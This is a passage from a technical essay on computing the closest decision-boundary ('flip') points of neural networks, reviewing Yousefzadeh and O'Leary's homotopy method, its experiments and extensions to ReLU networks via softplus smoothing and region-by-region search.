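The slope is largest at c = 0 and falls very quickly on either side. The chain rule gives the gradient of the scores with respect to the input by multiplying the weights and slopes of all the layers. If every signal in 12 layers lies two widths from zero, each slope is e⁻⁴, or 0.018, of its largest value, and the product of the slopes is e⁻⁴⁸, or about 10⁻²¹, of its largest value. The product can also become enormous. With s = 0.1, the largest slope is 11.3, and 12 such slopes multiply to about 4 × 10¹², not counting the weights.

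Researchers know this problem mainly from training, which uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. A search for flip points instead uses the gradient of the outputs with respect to the input, as Yousefzadeh (2019) points out in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models and Application of Homotopy Methods*, the dissertation that describes the algorithm most fully. A network can therefore have trained without trouble and still have outputs that are nearly flat around a particular image.

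Very small and very large gradients both make the equations for the closest boundary point ill-conditioned, so that small arithmetic errors cause large errors in the solution. If we ignore the curvature of the boundary and the gradient ∇g has length ε, the matrix J of that system has the eigenvalue 1 for every direction along the boundary and two others, (1 ± √(1 + 4ε²))/2. For small ε, these two are close to 1 and −ε². The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue in absolute value, is then about 1/ε². A gradient of 10⁻⁴ gives a condition number of 10⁸, and a gradient of 10⁻⁸ gives 10¹⁶, at which point 64-bit arithmetic may leave no correct digits. Large gradients affect J less, since the condition number grows only like ε. But a very steep score usually flattens out within a short distance, so a linear approximation is accurate only for tiny steps.

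Multiplying g by a large constant would work if the gradient were equally small everywhere, but it doesn't work for a network that is flat around the input and steep at the boundary.

### Algorithm A2: building the starting network

A2 changes only the activation widths and the last layer's biases, and keeps all the trained weights and the other biases.

The widths come first. The user chooses a small number τ, intended as a lower limit on the neurons' slopes, and A2 computes

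γ = √(ln(2/(τ√π))).

This is the point at which the slope of the plain error function has fallen to τ. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used values of τ between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, for which γ lies between 3.41 and 4.57. A2 then sends the input x through the network and does the following at each hidden layer:

1. It computes the incoming signals c from the previous layer's new outputs.
2. It sets the layer's width to the larger of 2/√π and max|c|/γ.
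3. It computes the layer's outputs, erf(c/s), with the new width and passes them on.

The first option in step 2, 2/√π (about 1.128), is the width at which a neuron's steepest slope is exactly 1. The second option keeps every signal in the layer within γ widths of zero, so that no neuron is deep in its flat region. A2 has to go through the layers in order because changing the width in one layer changes the signals in the next.

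If the new width exceeds 2/(τ√π), even a neuron with a signal of zero has a slope below τ, and A2 instead gives each neuron in the layer its own width. The published formula for these widths uses c where it should presumably use |c|. Taken literally, it would leave neurons with large negative signals saturated. This hardly matters, because with τ = 10⁻⁵ A2 only uses individual widths for signals above about 385,000, which hidden layers with inputs between −1 and 1 are unlikely to produce.

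After the last hidden layer, A2 adjusts the final biases so that x becomes a flip point between its own class i and another class j. It looks for the smallest change to the biases, in the L2 norm, that makes the logits of i and j equal and leaves all other logits lower. This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It is convex and has only one unknown per class, so standard software solves it easily.

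Suppose the widened network gives x the logits 8, 7 and 6. To make x a flip point between the first two classes, A2 lowers the first bias by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5, making both logits 7.5. For the first and third classes, it would lower the first bias by 1 and raise the third by 1, but all three logits would then be 7. The constraints only just exclude this three-way tie, so in practice the program needs a small margin.

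Starting the optimizer at a tie also helps with softmax, which Yousefzadeh and O'Leary keep in their constraints. With two classes, the slope of a softmax output z with respect to the difference between the logits is z(1 − z). This is largest at a tie, where it is 1/4, and falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when the logits differ by 20. Using the logits directly, as Carlini and Wagner had done, would avoid these small slopes altogether.

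### Algorithm A1: returning to the trained network

A1 divides the way back into η steps. At step k, every width and every final bias has moved a fraction k/η of the way from its starting value to its trained value:

s(k) = s(0) + (k/η)·(s_trained − s(0)),
b(k) = b(0) + (k/η)·(b_trained − b(0)).

In the earlier homotopy notation, t = k/η. At each step, an optimizer starts from the previous step's flip point and looks for the current network's flip point closest to x. The objective is always the distance to the original input x. After the last step, the widths and biases have their trained values again, and A1 returns the flip point it has found.

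Yousefzadeh and O'Leary recommend an interior-point method as the optimizer. Such methods handle inequality constraints by adding a penalty that grows without limit as the solution approaches the edge of the permitted region. They reduce the weight of this penalty as they converge, so they are in effect continuation methods themselves. But they often gain less from a warm start than other optimizers do. If the previous solution lies on the edge of the permitted region, for example because some pixels are completely black, an interior-point method first has to move away from that edge.

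A larger η keeps each starting point closer to the next solution but means solving more problems. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary got their best results with η between 1 and 10. With η = 1, A1 solves the problem directly on the trained network, starting from x, so there is no homotopy and the starting network has no effect. They recommend trying such a direct solve first and using the homotopy only if it fails.

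The starting widths depend on the input, and the starting biases depend on both the input and the pair of classes. A network that recognizes ten digits therefore requires nine paths for each image, and the nearest endpoint is the answer. Each iteration of the optimizer along a path requires the gradient of the outputs with respect to x. Yousefzadeh estimates that computing this gradient takes slightly less computation than computing the gradient of the loss for a single training example with respect to the first layer's weights.

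When some inputs are categorical, such as a person's marital status, the optimizer has to be combined with a search over the discrete choices. The solution can then jump from one category to another between steps. When it does, the path is not continuous, but the previous solution may still be a good starting point.

### One neuron in four steps

A single neuron is enough to show both algorithms at work. Let the score difference be

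g(x) = erf((x − 2)/s) + b,

with trained values s = 0.2 and b = 0. The only flip point is at x = 2, and the input is x₀ = 0.

The gradient at the input is 5.64·e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴³. A Newton step would be about 5 × 10⁴² long, although the flip point is only 2 away. Most optimizers treat a gradient this small as zero and stop at x₀.

The neuron's incoming signal is x₀ − 2 = −2. Since γ is at least 3.41, max|c|/γ is at most 0.59, so A2 sets the width to 1.128. The slope at x₀ becomes e^(−π), or 0.043. The output of the widened neuron is −0.988, and a bias of 0.988 makes x₀ a flip point. With η = 4, A1 then passes through these networks:

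| Step | s | b | Flip point | Slope at the flip point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.128 | 0.988 | 0 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.741 | 1.28 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.664 | 0.494 | 1.69 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0.432 | 0.247 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.00 | 5.64 |

The flip point covers almost two-thirds of the distance in the first step, which is also by far the hardest. In the network of step 1, the optimizer starts at 0, where the score difference is −0.26 and the slope is only 0.0087. A plain Newton step would jump to about 30, where the neuron is flat again. An optimizer that halves the step until the error decreases would land at 0.93 instead and converge from there. The later steps begin at steeper slopes of 0.53, 1.55 and 4.48, and even plain Newton iterations converge.

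The example needs both the wider activation and the new bias. If we change only the bias and leave s at 0.2, the flip point moves from 0 to 1.84 in the first step, and the optimizer has to find it from a point where the gradient is practically zero. If we change only the width, the flip point is at 2 from the beginning, and the slope at x₀ is 0.043, which is usable. But the score difference there is −0.988, so a Newton step is about 23 long, and the search starts far from any solution.

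### What kind of smoothing this is

For a single neuron, the widening is the same as Gaussian smoothing, which turns a width of s into √(s² + 2ρ²). Going from 0.2 to 1.128 therefore requires

ρ = √((1.128² − 0.2²)/2) ≈ 0.79.

ρ is about 0.62, 0.45 and 0.27 at the next three steps, and zero at the final step. So A1 lowers the smoothing width almost evenly in this example. The added bias only makes x₀ a flip point and is not part of the smoothing.

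The equivalence does not carry over to a whole network. One reason is that a single width for the whole layer doesn't correspond to a single ρ. If two neurons in the first layer have weight vectors of length 1 and 10, widening both from 0.2 to 1.128 corresponds to input noise of 0.79 for the first neuron and 0.079 for the second.

The second hidden layer adds a more serious discrepancy. Take two neurons in a row, with the output

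f(x) = erf((erf(x/0.2) − 0.5)/0.2).

This is almost a step, and it crosses zero at x = 0.095. Averaging f over Gaussian noise with ρ = 0.79 barely moves the crossing, to about 0.10, but widening both neurons to 1.128 moves it to 0.54. Input noise pushes the first neuron's output almost all the way to −1 or 1, so the second neuron still receives a clear signal. Widening makes the first neuron respond gradually, so x has to rise much further before that neuron's output reaches 0.5. In a network with 12 hidden layers, shifts like this can add up, and the starting network's boundary may be very different from the trained network's.

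A2 does not guarantee a smoother network, because it resets each width regardless of its trained value. For example, if training has produced a width of 3 and the signals in that layer are small, A2 sets the width to 1.128. This makes the activation steeper, which Gaussian smoothing never does. A simple fix is to use the trained width as a lower bound.

For smoothing methods in general optimization, *Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion* argues that a function with enough smoothing has a single minimum, so the result hardly depends on where the optimizer begins. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary instead build the starting problem around each input so that its solution is known. Because the starting network always has a flip point at x, their method avoids one difficulty of Gaussian smoothing, which can remove the boundary altogether. However, the starting problem need not resemble the trained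 network, and only the steps in between connect the two.

### What τ controls

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary state that A2 keeps the slope of each neuron between τ and 1, apart from the exceptional layers. The upper limit is correct, but the lower one leaves out a factor. A2 ensures that |c|/s is at most γ, which means that e^(−(c/s)²) is at least τ√π/2. The slope is therefore at least

2/(s√π) · τ√π/2 = τ/s.

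Since s is at least 1.128, the guaranteed limit is always lower than τ. Suppose the neuron in the example has an input of −18 instead of 0, so its signal is −20. With τ = 10⁻⁵, A2 sets the width to 5.86, and the slope is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶.

Neither limit accomplishes much, which matters more than the missing factor. A slope of 10⁻⁵ is already tiny, and the limit applies only to the starting network. In the example with the input at −18, the first of four steps narrows the activation to 4.45. This moves the flip point to about −1.6 and reduces the slope at −18, where the optimizer starts, to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The optimizer therefore starts on a plateau again, which the homotopy was supposed to prevent.

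A wider activation would help. For a given signal, the slope is largest when s = √2·|c|, where it is about 0.48/|c|. For a signal of −20, that gives a width of 28.3 and a slope of 0.024, more than 10,000 times the slope that A2 produces. After the first of four steps, the slope at −18 is still 0.022. However, the wider activation also makes the starting network almost linear and further from the trained one. A2, by contrast, widens an activation only as much as its very low limit requires.

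The limits also apply to single neurons, while the optimizer uses the gradient of the whole network. If the slopes in each of 12 layers were close to 10⁻⁵, their product would be around 10⁻⁶⁰, not counting the weights. This is a worst case, because only the neurons with the largest signals come near the limit, and gradients can pass through the others. The risk seems greatest in narrow networks. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's breast-cancer network has only five neurons in each of its last eight hidden layers, and if all five in a layer have slopes near zero, almost no gradient gets through.

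Gradients can still explode when every neuron's slope is at most 1, because A2 does not change the weights. Yousefzadeh bounds the input gradient by multiplying the largest possible slope in each layer by the norm of that layer's weight matrix, then multiplying the results across layers. With a maximum slope of 1 and a weight norm of 3 in all 12 hidden layers, the bound would exceed 500,000.

### What the path can miss

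Yousefzadeh and O'Leary write that a feasible start makes the optimization considerably easier. The homotopy in A1 provides starting points that are close to feasible, though strictly speaking none of them is feasible. The input x is a flip point of the starting network, but A1 never runs the optimizer on that network because the solution is already known. By the time the optimizer first runs, the widths and biases have changed, so x no longer satisfies the constraint. The same happens at each later step. In the one-neuron example, the first score difference is −0.26, compared with −1 for a direct solve, and more steps would bring it closer to zero.

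A1 takes equal steps in t however fast the flip point moves. At the start of the one-neuron path, the flip point moves at |gₜ|/|gₓ| = 1.06/0.043, or about 24.5 per unit of t, and by t = 0.1 it has reached 0.83. A method that measures progress by arc length would start with very small changes in t and make larger ones later. A1 doesn't do this, and it has no predictor either. Adding a predictor without shortening the steps would make things worse, because with Δt = 0.25 the tangent leads from 0 to about 6.1, past the flip point and far into the flat region on the other side.

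A1 also does not check for turning points. In this respect, it is Dunlavy and O'Leary's HOM method applied to a constrained problem, and like HOM it can guarantee at most a local minimum. Unlike their HOPE method, it follows only one point.

Before the first step, x is the global solution of the starting problem, since no flip point can be closer than a distance of zero. As in the earlier example with two boundaries, the path can still end at the wrong flip point. Consider a network with two neurons and the score difference

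g(x) = 20·erf((x − 2)/s) − erf((x + 1.5)/s) + b,

with trained values s = 0.2 and b = 20, and the input again at 0. The trained network has two flip points, at −1.5 and at about 1.72, so the closest one is on the left. A2 sets the width to 1.128 and the bias to 20.70. In this wider network, the neuron on the right has more influence at x = 0 because its output weight is 20 times larger, and the slope there is positive. As b falls, the flip point moves to the right, and with four steps it ends at 1.72.

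It is also hard to know when to use the homotopy. The instruction to try it if the direct solve fails works well when the optimizer reports finding no flip point. But the direct solve can also converge to a flip point that is not the closest, without any sign of failure. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary acknowledge that they cannot be sure of finding the global minimizer, and as a check they solved the same problems with optimizers from three other software packages.

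## What the 2019 experiments measured

The comparison with the three other software packages (NLopt, IPOPT and MATLAB's Optimization Toolbox) is also the most direct test of whether the homotopy finds closer flip points than a search on the trained network alone. In the dissertation, Yousefzadeh reports that the homotopy has a clear advantage on data with many categorical features and practically none on images. The other 2019 experiments compared flip points with a fixed-budget attack and with linear distance estimates, and their results depend much less on the homotopy.

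### Other solvers on the Adult Income data

The Adult Income dataset describes people by age, education, occupation and similar features, and labels each person by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. Yousefzadeh turned each record into 107 inputs. Six are numbers, such as age or capital gains, on a scale from 0 to 100. The rest are zeros and ones that encode eight categorical features, and a flip point must have exactly one active category for each feature. The network had 12 hidden layers, with only four neurons in the tenth, and classified 86.1% of the test records correctly.

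For 1,000 randomly chosen test records, Yousefzadeh divided the distance that the other solvers found by the distance that the homotopy found. The ratio was very close to 1 for nearly 60% of the records. For most of the rest, it was between 1 and 7, meaning that the homotopy found a closer flip point. It very rarely fell below 1, and never below 0.95. The clearest evidence that the homotopy can help find a feasible solution is that it always found a feasible flip point, while the other solvers found none for 14 records (1.4%).

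The homotopy needed 8.98 seconds per record on a 2017 laptop, and the other solvers needed 0.33 seconds. Yousefzadeh considers the extra time worthwhile, but the other solvers could have made about 27 attempts from different starting points in the same time. If each attempt had a 10% chance of finding the better flip point, 27 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of finding it. Dunlavy and O'Leary's earlier tests had shown that random restarts can beat a homotopy given the same amount of computation. Yousefzadeh does not report a comparison with η = 1 using the same optimizer and total time, which would have isolated the effect of the path.

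The categorical features may explain much of the advantage. For one person in the training data, the closest flip point that Yousefzadeh found changes six features:

| Feature | Input | Flip point | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | White | Asian or Pacific Islander | 2 |
| Employer | Private | State government | 2 |
| Spouse | Civilian | Armed forces | 2 |
| Capital loss | 1,902 | 1,862 | 0.16 |
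| Capital gain | 0 | 625 | 0.10 |
| Hours per week | 60 | 59.8 | 0.03 |

Switching a category changes one input from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which adds 2 to the squared distance. The three switches account for about 95% of the total squared distance of 6.29, which corresponds to a distance of 2.51. The optimizer therefore mainly has to choose which categories to switch. One unnecessary switch on top of a necessary one raises the distance from 1.41 to 2. The homotopy repeats this search at every step on a slightly different network, and this gives several chances to find a better combination. That could help even when the flip points don't form a continuous path.

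The narrow layers are another possible explanation, because gradients vanish most easily where a layer has few neurons, and the test can't separate the two explanations. The computing times suggest that the categories matter more than the size of the network. In their first paper, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used an Adult network with about 56,000 weights, compared with about 9,500 in the dissertation, yet finding a flip point took about 5 seconds instead of 9. They attribute the long times to the mixture of discrete and continuous features, since searches on their other datasets took less than a second.

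The advantage may also depend on the particular network or the solver settings. In *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020) used the homotopy and the same three packages on credit and income data, including another Adult network with 88 inputs. The algorithms almost always converged to the same point, and each search took less than a second. They give no separate figures for the Adult network, but disagreement on about 40% of its records would be hard to reconcile with that description.

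### Agreement on ships and planes

For the image experiments, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained a network to tell CIFAR-10 ships from planes. Its inputs were 200 wavelet coefficients per image, numbers that describe how brightness and color vary at coarse and fine scales. The network was fully connected, with 12 hidden layers of 40 to 700 neurons each and about 1.65 million weights. It classified 84.05% of the test images correctly.

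On this network, the homotopy and the solvers from the other packages almost always found the same flip point. Interior-point algorithms found a closer one for fewer than 5% of the images. The network is as deep as the Adult network and has more than 170 times as many weights, so neither depth nor size alone seems to make a direct search fail. Yousefzadeh writes that the homotopy sometimes found better solutions for larger networks with more than two classes, but gives no figures.

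Yousefzadeh and O'Leary take the agreement as a sign that they usually found the closest flip point. This is partly reasonable, because the packages include global as well as local algorithms. But local solvers that all start at the image can end at the same local minimum, and their agreement would then not be evidence about whether closer flip points exist elsewhere.

The boundary of this network is complicated enough for several local minima to exist. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary drew straight lines between all pairs of correctly classified ships in the test set, and 11% of these lines left the ship class. The remaining lines still connected every ship to every other, directly or through a chain of several lines, which shows that all the ships they tested lie in one connected region. They conclude that this region is star-shaped, but the chains don't show that, because a star-shaped region must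 contain a single point from which the straight line to every other point stays inside the region.

The choice of inputs made the search easier. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary acknowledge that an optimizer is more likely to find the global solution when there are fewer coefficients. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, about 15 times the number of inputs to their network. They checked that each flip point was a valid image and never found a pixel outside its permitted range, so the paths had none of the corners that such limits can cause. They expected their observations about adversarial examples to hold for networks trained on pixels and the homotopy to extend to convolutional and residual networks, but they tested neither.

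### A fixed-budget attack that went too far

The fixed-budget attack that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran on this network returned, for one image, an adversarial example at a distance of 0.494 although a flip point lay at 0.178. This looks like a failure to find the right part of the boundary, but the attack had moved in almost the right direction. The angle between its direction and the direction to the flip point was only 12.7 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 200 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. If the boundary were flat near the flip point, a line at 12.7 degrees would cross it at

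0.178 / cos(12.7°) ≈ 0.182,

which is only 2.5% farther than the closest point. The real boundary curves, and Yousefzadeh and O'Leary state only that the line crossed it at a distance much less than 0.494. Still, most of the gap between 0.494 and 0.178 probably arose because the attack continued after it had crossed the boundary.

Bisection would fix this with little computation. It evaluates the network halfway between the image and the adversarial example, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten evaluations would locate a crossing to within 0.0005. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary themselves note that bisection easily finds a flip point along a given direction.

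The example therefore supports the minimum-norm formulation, which Szegedy and colleagues had used in 2013 and Carlini and Wagner had developed further. It is not evidence for the homotopy, because direct solvers almost always found the same flip points on this network. The distance of 0.178 therefore probably didn't depend on following a path. The formulation also seems to have added little computing time, since Yousefzadeh and O'Leary report similar times for the flip point and the attack. However, they describe the attack's result for individual images and give no average over the dataset.

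DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack would have been more suitable competitors, since both look for small perturbations. The dissertation and the 2019 papers contain no distances obtained with either attack. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary object that DeepFool and similar methods do not try to find the closest point on the boundary. This is a little unfair to DeepFool, which is designed to look for the smallest change.

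### What a single gradient can do

On the ship-and-plane network, the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary was generally too small, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more. Elsayed and colleagues had used this estimate in 2018 to train networks with larger margins.

An estimate that is too small reveals something about the slopes. If g is the score difference and d is the true distance to the boundary, the linear estimate is g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖. The average slope on the way to the flip point is g(x)/d. Therefore

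d / estimate = ‖∇g(x)‖ / (g(x)/d),

which is the slope at the image divided by the average slope. A ratio of 20 means that the scores change 20 times as steeply at the image as they do on average along the way. An image on a plateau would show the opposite error, as in the earlier example with one saturated neuron.

Most images therefore did not lie on plateaus of this network, at least for the scores used in the estimate. This may be why solvers that started from the image worked so well without a homotopy. The homotopy is mainly meant to overcome vanishing gradients, and the ship-and-plane network apparently had few of them. A network with saturated scores, such as one trained with defensive distillation, would have been a harder test.

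The gradient gives a much better answer if one uses only its direction. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed this direction from each image toward the boundary, and the point where they crossed it was on average only 1.06 times as far away as the closest flip point they had computed. For 7% of the images, the line left the set of valid images before reaching the boundary, so the average presumably covers only the other 93%.

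They nevertheless call the gradient's direction unreliable, because the angle between it and the direction to the flip point was often large and tended to grow with the distance. This matters for interpretation, the original aim of the flip-point work, because finding which features would change a decision requires the right direction. It matters less for measuring robustness. Near a flat boundary, an error of 19 degrees increases the distance by only 6%, although the average may hide larger errors for individual images.

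A single gradient and a line search are therefore a strong baseline. The homotopy could shorten the distances on this network by only about 6% on average, unless all the solvers missed closer flip points. The 7% of images without a valid crossing need a method that accounts for the pixel limits, but an ordinary constrained optimizer can also do that.

### Using the distances to judge predictions

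Most of the other experiments used flip points to interpret networks. They show that the distances to these points are informative, which is indirect evidence that the searches worked. On MNIST, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained two networks on 100 wavelet coefficients per image, each with half of the training set. Both classified about 98% of the test images correctly. When a network misclassified an image, a flip point was almost always close by. Softmax scores were a less reliable sign of error, since more than 73% of the mistakes had a score of at least 80%. For example, one network classified an 8 as a 3 with a score of 98%. The closest flip point between 3 and 8 was 0.16 from the image, while the closest one for the next nearest class, 5, was 0.56 away.

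The pattern was similar in a set of 569 breast-tissue samples. The average distance to the closest flip point was 0.022 for misclassified test samples and 0.103 for correctly classified ones, even though every mistake had a softmax score of at least 97.4%. However, the test set was small, and the model's accuracy of 94.7% implies only about six mistakes.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also used the distances to select training data. They trained a new network on only the 9,463 MNIST images that lay within 0.75 of a flip point, and it reached a test accuracy of 97.9%. Networks trained on random subsets of the same size averaged 96.2% over 50 trials, and training on the images farthest from their flip points gave 90.6%. Separately, they added a flip point for each misclassified training image to the full training set, with the correct label, which raised the accuracy from 98.2% to 98.6%.

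These uses require much less precision than a robustness measurement. A ranking of images by distance would stay the same if every distance were 6% too large, so the search along the gradient, which takes less computation, might have selected nearly the same training images.

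## ReLU networks and full-size images

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary wrote in 2019 that their homotopy would extend easily to convolutional and residual networks. This is plausible for the convolutions and residual connections themselves, because neither introduces a kink. A convolution is a linear map that uses the same weights at every position in the image, and a residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. But most image networks also use the ReLU activation, max(0, c), and many use max pooling, which passes on the largest of several neighboring values. Both of these functions have kinks. The 2019 appendix assumes that a network has differentiable activations and no max pooling. For other networks, it suggests subgradients (any slope between those on the two sides of a kink) and warns that these can make the optimization require more computation. The largest network in the 2019 experiments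 had 2,304 inputs, while a 224 × 224 color photograph, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528.

### What a ReLU does to the path

Algorithm A2 makes a network easier to attack by widening its activations. This doesn't help with a ReLU, because ReLU(c/s) = ReLU(c)/s. Widening changes the slope but leaves the flat part flat and the kink in the same place.

The kinks divide the input space into regions. Within a region, each neuron stays on or stays off, and the scores are linear. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) describes each region as a polytope with one inequality per hidden neuron. A path of flip points can turn suddenly when it crosses into another region, and a tangent from before the crossing then no longer follows the path.

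Newton's method has a different problem. Inside a region, the second derivatives of the score difference g are zero, so the Newton step goes straight to the closest flip point of the current linear piece, even if that point lies in another region. Take an input at (0, 0) and

g(x) = 1 + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂) − x₁.

The other class occupies a wedge whose tip, at (1, 0), is the closest flip point. Suppose the corrector starts with x₂ slightly above zero, where g = 1 + x₂ − x₁. The closest zero of this piece is (0.5, −0.5). There x₂ is negative and g = 1 − x₂ − x₁, so the next step leads to (0.5, 0.5), and the one after that returns to (0.5, −0.5). The method alternates between these two points forever, and g is 1 at both, as it is at the input.

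The equations have no solution at the tip, so shorter steps in t would not help. They require the line back to the input to be perpendicular to the boundary, and the boundary has no perpendicular at a corner. Such corners are common. Croce and Hein report that the smallest perturbation within a region typically ends where more than one of the region's constraints is active.

### Two smooth replacements

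Softplus rounds off the kink:

softplus(c) = ln(1 + e^(βc))/β.

The sharpness β controls how closely softplus follows the ReLU. The error is largest at c = 0, where it is (ln 2)/β, or about 0.69/β. The slope is 1/(1 + e^(−βc)), which is never zero.

The other replacement averages the ReLU over Gaussian noise of width ρ:

E[ReLU(c + ρu)] = c·Φ(c/ρ) + ρ·φ(c/ρ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The error is again largest at zero, where it is ρ/√(2π), or about 0.40ρ, and the slope is Φ(c/ρ).

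For an attack, softplus has the advantage of a longer tail than the Gaussian average. With β = 1 and ρ = 1.74, the two functions have the same largest error and similar slopes at c = −2 (0.12 for softplus and 0.125 for the Gaussian average). At c = −20, however, the slope of softplus is 2 × 10⁻⁹, while the slope of the Gaussian average is about 6 × 10⁻³¹.

To see softplus at work, take g(x) = ReLU(x − 2) − 0.5 with the input at 0. The only flip point is at 2.5. The gradient at the input is exactly zero, so a gradient method cannot start. With softplus and β = 1, the slope is 0.12, and Newton's method moves to 3.13, 1.93, 1.60 and 1.57, where the smoothed function has its flip point. Raising β then leads back to the ReLU:

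| Activation | Slope at the input | Flip point | Slope at the flip point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.12 | 1.57 | 0.39 |
| Softplus, β = 2 | 0.018 | 2.27 | 0.63 |
| Softplus, β = 4 | 0.0003 | 2.46 | 0.86 |
| Softplus, β = 8 | 0.0000001 | 2.498 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |

Jumping directly from β = 1 to the ReLU would fail because 1.57 lies on its flat part. From 2.27, one Newton step on the ReLU gives exactly 2.5.

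In the wedge example, softplus moves the closest flip point to 1 + 2 ln 2/β, which is 1.14 for β = 10. It also adds a second derivative of β/2 across the corner, so Newton's method converges if it starts close enough. But the rounded part of the corner is about 1/β wide, so the starting point must be closer as β rises.

Errors accumulate across the layers of a deep network. Both replacements lie above the ReLU everywhere, so the errors they introduce in a layer all have the same sign. If the absolute weights into each neuron sum to 3, each layer can triple the error it receives and add at most ln 2/β of its own. After 12 layers, the error bound is about 266,000 times ln 2/β. In practice, positive and negative weights should cancel much of this error, but a strongly smoothed network may still have a very different boundary from the original.

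Researchers have mostly used softplus for other purposes. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) manipulates the explanations of a model's predictions, which requires differentiating those explanations. The attack replaces the ReLUs with softplus during optimization and restores them for evaluation, which amounts to a homotopy with a single jump. *Playing the network backward* (2026) concerns attribution, which measures how much each input contributed to an output. It treats a network as a game with a choice between stopping and continuing at each activation, and it shows that softplus results from adding a reward for randomness, weighted by a temperature θ. Softplus(c) is the maximum of pc + θ·H(p) over all probabilities p, where H is the entropy and θ = 1/β. This also explains the error bound, since a choice between two options has an entropy of at most ln 2. The optimal p is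 the slope of softplus, and the paper proves that its attribution method recovers the gradient of the softplus network exactly. The result could help interpret a smoothed surrogate, but it does not address whether flip points of the surrogate lead to flip points of the ReLU network.

### Max pooling and pixel bounds

Max pooling has a kink wherever two values tie for the largest. For two values, max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), so we can smooth the difference with either replacement. For n values, the counterpart of softplus is

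ln(e^(βc₁) + … + e^(βcₙ))/β,

which exceeds the true maximum by at most ln n/β. For the common 2 × 2 window, this is 1.39/β, twice the error of a softplus neuron. The gradient now reaches all four values instead of only the largest. Independent Gaussian noise on the four values raises their average maximum by at most 1.03ρ. Average pooling is linear and needs no smoothing.

Pixel bounds cause kinks even if the network is smooth. If every pixel must stay between 0 and 1, the closest flip point satisfies x = clip(x₀ − μ∇g), where clip moves any value outside the range to the nearest bound. Clipping a value v gives ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1), and replacing each ReLU with softplus makes this expression smooth and keeps it strictly between 0 and 1.

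A path changes direction when the set of active bounds changes. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₀ = (0.9, 0.5), and the boundary x₁ + x₂ = b moves away from it as b rises from 1.4 to 1.8. At first, both pixels rise at half the speed of b. At b = 1.6, the first pixel reaches its upper bound of 1, and the second then rises twice as fast. The path ends at (1, 0.8), which is 0.316 from the input. Without the bound, it would have ended at (1.1, 0.7), which is 0.283 from the input. A tangent step from b = 1.55 to b = 1.65 gives (1.025, 0.625), and clipping the first pixel to 1 reduces the sum to 1.625, short of the 1.65 needed to reach the boundary.

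An active-set method handles pixel bounds by fixing each pixel that reaches a bound and solving for the others. It releases a pixel when the multiplier of its bound changes sign, which means moving the pixel back inside would shorten the perturbation. MNIST images are mostly black background, so hundreds of bounds can be active from the start, and many can change as the gradient changes direction along the path.

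### Crossing linear regions one at a time

A method can also follow the straight pieces between the kinks instead of smoothing the kinks. In numerical analysis, piecewise linear continuation does this even for smooth functions. It divides the space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and replaces the function in each simplex with the linear function that agrees with it at the corners. The solution path through a simplex is then a line segment. Where the segment leaves the simplex, the method replaces one corner to get the neighboring simplex and continues. It needs no derivatives, but it suits only small and medium dimensions, partly because the path may cross a great many simplices.

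A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of its input space. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) follow a path through these regions. They draw a line from the input to an example of the target class and record the network's outputs along it. Then they start again from the input and reproduce these outputs by changing only a few pixels. In each region, they find the direction to move by inverting a small matrix.

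When there are as many free pixels as classes, the path can get stuck at a region's edge because the linear map on the far side points back across it. Shamir and colleagues call this a reflection. It happens when the determinant of the matrix changes sign, so it is a turning point in the continuation sense. Arc-length stepping would cross the edge by moving backwards along the recorded outputs. Shamir and colleagues instead free one more pixel and choose a random direction on the far side. On an MNIST network with 256 hidden units, they could give a 7 the output scores of any other digit by changing the same 11 pixels, but attempts with 10 pixels failed. Many runs did not reach the end of the path, and the method allows pixel values outside the permitted range. They say the method is slower than gradient attacks and has no practical advantage over them.

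Their method keeps the number of changed pixels small but does not look for the closest flip point in L2. Croce and Hein considered tracking the boundary from region to region to reach that point, but found that this does not work in practice. The best point in a region usually lies at a corner, so the next region is not unique. If k neurons are at their switching points there, up to 2ᵏ regions meet, which is more than a million for k = 20.

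They therefore choose regions at random, some near the best point so far and some farther away. Finding the closest flip point in one region is a convex quadratic program, even with pixel bounds. Their attack starts from DeepFool's result and checks at most 1,531 regions. On two MNIST networks with 50 and 65 hidden units, it matched the true distances found by an exact solver for all 50 images tested. Carlini–Wagner perturbations averaged 1.03 and 1.07 times the true distance, and DeepFool's averaged 1.12 and 1.14 times. The worst results were about 1.45 and 1.6 times the true distance. On such small networks, a better search can therefore shorten the Carlini–Wagner perturbations by only a few percent on average, but by much more for some images.

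Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, search the regions in an order that guarantees the closest flip point. Their algorithm, GeoCert, works as follows:

1. It computes the distance from the input to each face of the region that contains it and puts the faces in a queue.
2. It takes the nearest face from the queue. If the face is part of the decision boundary, the search is over.
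3. Otherwise, crossing the face switches exactly one ReLU, barring coincidences. GeoCert adds the faces of the region on the other side to the queue and returns to step 2.

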